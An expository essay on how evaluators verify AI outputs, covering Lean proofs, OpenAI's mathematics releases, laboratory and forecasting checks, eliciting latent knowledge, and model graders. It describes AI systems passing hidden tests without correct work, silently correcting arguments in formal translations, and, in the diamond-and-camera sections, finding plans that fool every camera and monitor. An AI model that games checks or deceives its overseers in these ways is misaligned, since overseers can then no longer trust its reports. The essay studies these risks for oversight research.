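Failing to prove a claim in Lean doesn't show that the claim is false. Lean checks only the proofs that someone submits, so a statement without a proof may be false, very hard to prove, or badly translated into Lean.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

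Even when the formal statement is right, a formal proof may not match the argument that someone has written in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead of (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

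The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's answer was that some solutions "blow up", or stop being well behaved after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof.

Bastounis and his colleagues compared the two and found steps that didn't match. One step in the paper limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by the size of a second function and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. In symbols, the paper states that

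‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>,

where the subscript on each pair of bars gives the number of derivatives that count towards the size. The corresponding Lean result has *m* + 5 on the right. That makes it weaker, since including another derivative can make the right side larger but never smaller. The Lean proof reached its result by a different calculation, so it doesn't confirm the paper's step. In a second case, both the inequality and the method of proving it were different.

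Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say it still needs the scrutiny that any other proof would get. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen also thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

How much the mismatch matters depends on which claim an evaluator is checking. The Lean proof is excellent evidence that solutions can blow up, but someone has to read the paper to judge whether its argument is valid.

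Bastounis and his colleagues also argue that no general procedure could produce faithful translations. A faithful translation has to resolve the text's ambiguities, and they prove that doing this in general is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. But their result concerns all possible texts, and doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one Lean file. They made such a comparison themselves, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

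### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from the model behind the company's Navier–Stokes proof. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

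In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reported that about 42% of the main results in the AI mathematical work OpenAI published had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned from the start that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two used a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument. But a model told to produce something Lean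 accepts might have quietly corrected the sign in its translation, as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorisation, leaving the error in the manuscript.

Mathematicians must still judge the results that have no Lean proof, and the manuscripts make this difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or correctable but thinks that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, the model's answer called it "a serious hallucination". An evaluator should give that opinion far less weight than a Lean proof or a specific mistake that someone can point to.

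Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A proof check can show that a theorem is true, but not how often the model succeeds. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems it attempted. A reader who saw only the manuscripts might have guessed a far higher rate.

### Whether a proof is a check against reality

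Philosophers disagree about what a proof is about. Some think numbers exist independently of us, so a proof establishes facts about them if its axioms are true of them. Others think mathematics concerns only what follows from the axioms we choose.

An evaluator doesn't have to settle this, because on either view, whether a statement follows from a set of axioms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The sign error in the withdrawn manuscript was an error before anyone noticed it, and would still have been one if every reader had approved the proof. In that sense, a proof check tests a claim against something other than opinion.

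However, it doesn't test any claim about mountains or water. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. If some solutions of the equations blow up, we learn that the equations can't describe water in those circumstances, not that water itself might blow up.

In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe the basic forces of nature. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't check it. As Hindustan Times points out, many physicists don't much mind whether there is a proof, because the theory's predictions already match their measurements. Those measurements are better evidence than a proof for the physicists' claim that the theory describes the world, and a flaw in the proof wouldn't change them.

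### Testing a model's hypothesis in a laboratory

Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could suggest treatments that nobody had tried. They asked it for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that would work together against a type of breast cancer cell while doing less harm to a comparable type of cell that doesn't form tumours. They then measured the drugs' effects on both types of cell in the laboratory.

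The researchers were looking for synergy, where two drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Suppose one drug leaves 80% of the cancer cells alive and the other leaves 70%. If they act independently, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% should survive both. By one common definition, the drugs are synergistic if fewer than that survive.

In the first round, 3 of the 12 pairs had higher synergy scores than the comparison pairs, which the researchers had included because they expected them to work. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results, asked for new suggestions and tested four of them. Three had positive synergy scores. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a positive score is easier to get than a score higher than those of the comparison pairs, and the researchers tested only four of the new suggestions.

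The scores depended on how many cells survived, but the researchers had chosen the cells, the doses, the comparison pairs and the definition of synergy. Each choice can lead to a mistake. At the wrong dose, a synergistic pair may appear useless. With 12 pairs to test, a pair may also score well by chance, so a careful laboratory repeats the measurement. To conclude that GPT-4 has good judgement about drugs, we would need to know how often randomly chosen pairs do as well.

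The experiment also confirmed only the narrow claim that the drugs kill cells in a dish. It wasn't designed to test whether they work in patients or are safe for them, and drugs that kill cells in a dish may be useless or dangerous in a patient.

Still, laboratory tests can distinguish an unknown but effective pair of drugs from one that GPT-4 made up for no reason, which no collection of published answers can do. Both pairs could count as hallucinations under Floridi and colleagues' definition. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations are useful to science because they are new, testable hypotheses. Nine of the first 12 pairs did no better than the comparison pairs, and nothing in how GPT-4 presented them would have revealed which nine.

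### Scoring a forecast

An evaluator can also ask about something that hasn't happened yet. A forecaster, human or model, gives a probability for an event, and the evaluator waits to see whether it occurs. She usually computes the **Brier score**, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a forecast *f* it is

(*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

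The score rewards honesty. If an event's real probability is *p*, a forecast of *f* has an average score of

*p*(1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*f*<sup>2</sup> = (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. So a forecaster can't expect to gain by overstating or understating her confidence.

On a single question, however, the worse forecaster often wins. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.8. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the better score, 0.04 against 0.09, so she wins 70% of the time although her forecast is wrong. On average she does worse by only 0.01 a question. To find out whose probabilities are better, they would have to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind, enough for the expected gap between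 their average scores to be twice its standard error.

### How a question gets its answer

The writer of a forecasting question has to specify the event, a deadline and a source for determining the outcome. Forecasters call the final decision the question's **resolution**. Someone records this reference answer after the forecasts have been made, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other reference answer.

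Suppose someone had asked in early 2019 whether that year's survey would find Mont Blanc below 4,808 metres, to be resolved by the surveyors' announcement by the end of the year. The true answer was yes, but the surveyors withheld their reading until 2021. If the question's author had resolved it as "no" because there was no announcement, a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.9 would have received a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.01. The author could have prevented this by specifying how to resolve the question if no announcement came.

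Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* entirely from questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. New questions are generated automatically, some from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others about whether a figure in a regularly updated dataset, such as an economic statistic, will have risen by a certain date. The answers come later from the market's resolution or the updated dataset. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, expert human forecasters did better than the best model.

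In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published an update called *How well can large language models predict the future?* It compared models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, was 0.101. These are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. Models had already overtaken the typical member of the public, and would match the superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The comparison included no models released in 2026, so it is a poor guide to whether models or superforecasters are more accurate now.

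### Answers that nobody can have copied

Forecasting avoids the problem that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. GPT-5.2 could recall the Django programmers' solution to a problem because it was online before the model's training ended. Next month's inflation rate isn't online yet, so a model that does well on many questions like this can't have memorised the answers. It also can't share a mistake with whoever recorded the answers, because nobody had recorded them when the model made its forecasts.

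This holds only if the evaluator collects the forecasts in advance. If the evaluator avoids waiting by asking about past events that happened after the model's training data ends, a model that can search the web may find the results, and even one that can't may have learned more recent facts than its developers intended.

An answer that nobody has published may also already exist, as the surveyors' withheld reading did in 2020.

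A model can copy other people's forecasts. If a prediction market gives an event a 73% chance, a model that repeats the figure will probably score well without doing any forecasting of its own. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can reason about the future should compare its score with the market's. If she only wants to know whether she can rely on its forecasts, it doesn't matter where they came from, because the outcome is as strict a test of a copied forecast as of an original one.

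### One more representation

Someone who agrees with Neurath can object that none of these checks gets beyond representations, because in each case the evaluator compares the model's output with another piece of text or another number. The test run produces a log, the laboratory reports a synergy score, the answer to the forecasting question is recorded in a dataset, and Lean displays a message when it accepts a proof.

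That description is accurate, but it leaves out what determined the content of the second text. An annotator labels a claim "true" because she believes it. The number of cells that survived GPT-4's drug combinations didn't depend on whether anyone believed the combinations would work. Schlick made the same point about Galle's sighting of Neptune.

The evaluator needs a record that is independent of opinion and would probably have been different if the claim had been false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees meets only the first condition, because it gives the same reading at any temperature. If a set of tests passes 90% of correct patches and 10% of incorrect ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by nine. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a person's acceptance of an answer she couldn't check multiplied the odds by about 1.1. If a model has found out what the hidden tests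 look for and can pass them whether or not its patch works, the factor falls to 1, and a pass is no evidence that the patch is correct.

People's opinions can get into a test log through the tests. Whoever wrote the pylint tests did so before any model had attempted the problem, so they can't have been judging a model's patch. But they had an opinion about what the new function should be called, and the tests rejected working patches because of it.

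## Claims that no human can label

An evaluator can use an outcome check only if she can carry it out before she has to decide. Suppose a model proposes a plan that nobody can understand and claims that it will work. She can't judge the claim by reading the plan, and if failure would be disastrous, she can't try the plan either.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a case like this. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault that has a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

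Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the forecast video. The video may show the diamond on its pedestal because the system has stopped a thief, or because the thief has left a fake or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place.

To forecast what the camera will show once the screen is up, the predictor must account for the screen, so it has information about the tampering that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They call this problem **eliciting latent knowledge**.

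The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in the others. But this training could produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** uses the predictor's state to report where the diamond is. The **human simulator** reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but if a video fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator also answers that it is safe.

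### Why more labels don't help

Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get every one right. Both reporters match all the labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. Both would also get full marks on another 10,000 such videos. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes. More labels of this kind therefore either make no difference or favour the wrong reporter.

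It could help to have someone operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video himself. He would know about the trick because he had carried it out, just as the DeepFact researchers knew which sentences were false because they had inserted the mistakes. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these videos wrong.

But a reporter could also simulate a viewer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. This reporter would get these videos right but still fail if the AI system used a trick that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think that training such assistants might take far more computing power than training the vault's system. In that case, the system could still use tricks that people wouldn't know about, even with the assistants' help.

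### Choosing a reporter by how it works

Even if the two reporters give the same answers in training, one could try to favour the direct translator because of how it computes them. For example, the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might make training less likely to produce it. But if the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, translating its state into facts about a diamond could be more complicated than imitating a person.

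Another idea is to penalise a reporter that answers only after the predictor has computed the video, because the human simulator would seem to need the video. However, a thief may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The human simulator can then answer "safe" early, because it is already clear that nobody will notice a theft.

A third idea is to look for inconsistencies between cases. A reporter that admits tampering in one case but denies it in a nearly identical one, where the tampering is harder to see, is probably simulating people. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could also learn to keep its answers consistent. They doubt that consistency checks could exclude every false story and so determine the truth on their own. Schlick had made the same point about fairy tales, which can be consistent and still false.

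In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one suggestion, which was to require that a small change in the predictor's state never cause a large change in the reporter's answers. But if the predictor stores its view of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly while greatly changing what it represents. The group awarded 32 prizes, though it had found possible counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

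Such a counterexample shows only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in some conceivable case, because they worry about systems far more capable than today's. They think it plausible that training on simple cases would produce an honest reporter in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of finding a method that works even in the worst case.

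Even the direct translator reports only what the predictor has learned, so if the predictor is wrong about the diamond, the translator will be wrong too. A solution would therefore give the evaluator faithful reports from a well-informed predictor, but she would still need some reason to trust that the predictor is right.

### Consistency instead of labels

In 2022, researchers tried to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labels. Their method, **contrast-consistent search**, comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question they write one statement that answers yes and another that answers no. They run the model on both and record its internal activity. Then they train a probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true. If the probabilities are *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, the probe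 has to minimise the average of

(*p*<sup>+</sup> + *p*<sup>−</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

But the formula has no term for truth. The probe gets a perfect result on a question by giving 1 to either statement and 0 to the other. With 100 questions, there are 2<sup>100</sup> perfect sets of verdicts, and reversing all the verdicts in any of them gives another. So someone still has to say which end of the scale means "true".

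In practice, the probe can find only features that are easy to read from the model's internal activity, which excludes nearly all of those sets. Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this still doesn't exclude enough of them. They point out that a probe could satisfy the formula by tracking whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and they credit *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) with a similar argument. A probe could also satisfy the formula by tracking what a human viewer would conclude about the diamond. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is just their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge, though it may be something else.

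Training probes on labelled sentences doesn't remove this difficulty. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a test of such probes, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges the same risk for its own probes, which were tested only on fairly small models.

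Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough to identify a model's beliefs. They also require that the same representation work for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic, and that the model use it to produce its output. These conditions make it less likely that a probe has found an accidental pattern. The conditions might not exclude a model's representation of what people believe, since that representation would help the model predict human writing.

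### Labels that predict one another

A newer method asks the model to label a whole set of claims so that each label is predictable from the rest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by

*U* = *α* Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other labelled claims) − *I*.

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for claim *x*<sub>*i*</sub> after reading the other claims with their labels. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labeled correct, and *α* sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency.

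There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if they raise the score. Otherwise usually discard them, and do so more strictly as the search goes on.
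5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to a claim that already has a label.

The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced. This worked as well as training on the benchmarks' own labels, both on TruthfulQA and on a test of whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. Without this training, the model often did no better than chance.

The model's labels on TruthfulQA mostly agreed with the truth, which is somewhat surprising because common misconceptions might also predict one another well. However, TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, so the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

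Wen and colleagues also chose a task that people do badly. Given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, the task is to say which the man wrote. The five annotators were right 60% of the time and the model 80%. The annotators never contradicted themselves, but their labels were often wrong. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had said about themselves, so they didn't depend on the annotators' ability to guess.

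The method fails if the right answer depends on something the model doesn't associate with the task. The researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, as they had expected. An evaluator couldn't have seen from the labels alone that this set was wrong and the one for the blog posts mostly right. The researchers found out by comparing both sets with answers they already had.

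*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods succeed. It treats this method, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own answers as ways to maximise, at least approximately, the joint probability that the original model gives to all its answers. The paper proves that this works if the original model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produced the data. The method can therefore bring out what a model learned in its first training and make its answers more consistent, but it can also make a mistaken model more consistently wrong, as Wolff was.

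### From easy questions to hard ones

Christiano and colleagues' first idea is to train a model on cases people can judge and rely on the result elsewhere. This is an example of **easy-to-hard generalisation**. To test whether it works, researchers train a model on easy questions and try it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. In **weak-to-strong generalisation**, a capable model learns from labels given by a weaker model, or by people who are often wrong, and researchers measure whether it becomes more accurate than those labels.

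A model can become more accurate than its teachers if their mistakes have no pattern. Suppose 70% of their true-or-false labels are right and the errors are random. Nothing in the questions predicts the errors, so the rule that best fits the labels is to give the true answer. A model that finds this rule matches 70% of the labels and is right every time. But if the teachers accept every false claim that is well written, the model can learn to do the same. It then matches all of their labels and is right only 70% of the time, like the human simulator.

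The blog posts are a small real example. Wen and colleagues used 48 pairs as examples for the model, and the annotators' labels for these were right only 53.8% of the time. The model did worse when guided by those labels than when it produced its own.

Tests on hard questions are also limited when experts supply the answers. A model that has learned to imitate experts will pass, and the evaluator learns little about questions the experts can't answer. A better test uses questions that people can't answer reliably but whose answers are available from another source, such as the bloggers' descriptions of themselves, a laboratory measurement or a later event.

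Even on questions with known answers, these methods may do worse than early results suggested. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been testing the methods on unusually convenient datasets. Truth was often the most prominent feature of the claims, the training sets were balanced, and every question had an answer that the model could give. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and no method performed reliably well on any of them. Combining several methods helped only partly. Fabien Roger co-wrote both this paper and Wen and colleagues' more optimistic one.

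Someone evaluating real claims probably has none of these advantages. Most of the claims may be true, some may be too vague to have an answer, and the most obvious difference between them may be how confidently they are worded.

### A model as the grader

Language models now do much of the grading when answers are too long for a simple comparison. The grading model only has to compare two texts if it is given a reference answer, but otherwise it has to determine whether the answer is true. Whoever runs the evaluation then needs some reason to trust its verdict.

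Even the easier task has to be tested. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions people had typed into Google, with long reference answers mostly from Wikipedia. For each answer, a program that uses language models produced a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more errors. In one answer about American independence, the first corrupted version changes 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and the next also changes the year to 1781. A good grader should score each version lower than the one before.

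| Grader | Correlation of score with level of error | Correlation of rank order |
|---|---|---|
| Six models that gave a score directly | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Three systems that split the answer into claims and checked each | −0.82 to −0.87 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

A perfect grader would score −1 on rank order. Checking claim by claim worked better than asking for a single score. Larger models had no clear advantage. The experiments first appeared at a workshop in 2025, so they don't show how well the latest models grade.

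The test may also be unfair to some graders. In the independence example, the question was which country the United States won independence from. The first three corrupted versions still give British rule as the answer, and only the fourth changes it to Spanish. A grader that scored only whether the question was answered correctly could reasonably give four of the five versions the same score.

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether their program made errors of the intended severity by asking two people to compare its versions with an expert's, without knowing which was which. The two gave the same verdict on 41 of 80 pairs, compared with about 36 expected by chance. They seldom preferred opposite versions, and the researchers take the many ties as evidence that the program does as well as the expert. But if people can hardly tell the versions apart, their agreement is weak evidence that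 the errors have exactly the intended severity.

This can start a regress. The evaluator trusts the grader because it did well on corrupted answers, and trusts the corrupted answers because two people found them acceptable, so someone could ask for a test of those two people. The regress stops for one question, because the researchers know without asking anyone's opinion that 5 August differs from the reference answer, though this doesn't establish whether the reference answer is true.

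### What a supervisor can learn from text

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use two theorems to argue that no grader can do the harder task if it sees only the model's text.

Their example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondria. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. They call a model honest if, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, it answers correctly when an answer exists and declines when none does. The theorem assumes that the model's response depends only on the question, which is the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, the model would have to give the answer with probability at least 1 − *ε* and also decline with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this is impossible if *ε* is below one half.

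The proof is valid, but its assumption is strong. A model trained in a world where the study exists may have read it, and would then answer differently from a model trained in the other world. The theorem shows only that a model can't be honest about the study without some information about which world it is in.

In the second theorem, the model has such information, in the form of retrieved documents, and its answers are rewarded by a supervisor who can do only a limited amount of checking. If an answer about the study would take more checking than she can do in either world, she sees the same text in both and gives it the same reward. Training on her rewards therefore can't teach the model to give that answer where the study exists and decline where it doesn't.

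This applies well to claims like those about the diamond, though the conclusion is close to the assumption that she can't check them. Mason and Anand checked their formal results by computer, and they say the real question is whether their definitions describe actual systems.

They also show that adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on. If the first judge's report leaves out the sign of a fabrication, no later judge can recover it. They note an exception for a judge who goes back to the original output or sees something new, such as the documents the model retrieved.

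As a remedy, Mason and Anand suggest that developers release the model's **entropy**, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of which had no answer because, for example, the disease in the question didn't exist. Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were right. Checking the 30% that were most suspicious based on their entropy raised this to 90.2%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83% at best.

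But choosing by the length of the response, which anyone can see, raised it to 87.6%. The models' stated confidence was also informative, because they were more confident when they made things up. Trusting the more confident answers scored 0.28 to 0.36 at distinguishing good answers from fabrications, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so trusting the less confident ones would have scored 0.64 to 0.72. Text can therefore help on average, even though some fabrications can't be detected from it. Mason and Anand's better objection is that a developer can easily train a model to write shorter answers or sound less sure, and that entropy is harder to fake. They leave open whether training could also break the link between entropy and accuracy.

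### The evaluators' own evaluator

Mason and Anand designed the questions, so they knew which ones had answers, but to produce these figures they still needed a grader to decide which responses were right. Their first grader, a program that looked for certain words, was only 68.8% accurate. For instance, it failed to recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial.

Mason and Anand replaced the earlier grader with a program for simple facts and a language model for the rest. One of them then reviewed 80 randomly chosen responses and agreed with the new grader on 75. They also disclose that the grading model was one of the four models they were testing. They conclude that their evaluation has the problem their theorems describe.

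With 5 disagreements in 80, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. Entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on how many responses were checked. If the grader's errors were unrelated to length or entropy, they probably made this difference look smaller. But if the grader misjudged long responses more often, its errors could have created part of the difference. In the review, the grader had judged two responses too generously and three too strictly, which is too few errors to tell whether they depended on length.

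### When agreement is evidence

Mason and Anand think that a program, a model and a person together give a better estimate than any of them alone. That is right if the three make different mistakes.

Suppose that two checks each pass 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so that one pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. Two passes multiply them by 81 if the errors are independent, but still only by 9 if the second check repeats the first, like a witness who repeats what another told him. In between, let *φ* be the correlation between their verdicts on false claims. Both then pass a false claim with probability

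0.1<sup>2</sup> + *φ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

If *φ* is 0.5, this is 5.5% instead of 1%. If the correlation is the same for true claims, two passes multiply the odds that a claim is true by only about 16.

Adding more checks doesn't solve this if they all share some mistakes. Suppose that 2% of false claims would pass every check an evaluator could add, because all the checks draw on the same mistaken text. Then passing any number of checks can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/0.02 = 50.

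She can estimate that 2% only from claims she already knows are false. If she plants 150 errors and none passes every check, probably fewer than 2% of errors of that kind would pass them all. She can't get the figure from the checks' verdicts alone. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, assumes that the checks' errors are independent, so it can't show whether they are.

For claims that nobody can label, she has no such sample, or only one made up of easier claims, so she has to ask what would make each check fail. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, even if different companies built them. Entropy and a search for the cited paper are a better pair of checks, because searching a publication database doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Mason and Anand found that their models' invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, so entropy is misleading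 there. Adding the search raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when they checked 30% of the responses, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when they checked 10%.

Agreement between automatic graders can be hard to interpret even when there is a human label. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier study that looked at 80 examples on which its three best graders all disagreed with the label. The label was wrong in 35 of them, and presumably all three graders were wrong in the other 45.

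Checks that fail separately on ordinary claims can fail together when a system searches for something that passes them all. The diamond's owners could install more cameras and have them watch one another, and a thief who didn't know about the cameras would be unlikely to fool them all by accident. But the AI system searches for plans that look good on every camera, so it may find some that fool them all. If there are a thousand such plans for every plan that protects the diamond, and the system picks at random among those that look good, it will protect the diamond about once in a thousand attempts. Christiano and colleagues still recommend independent sensors, but they don't want the diamond's safety to depend on having more cameras than the system can fool.
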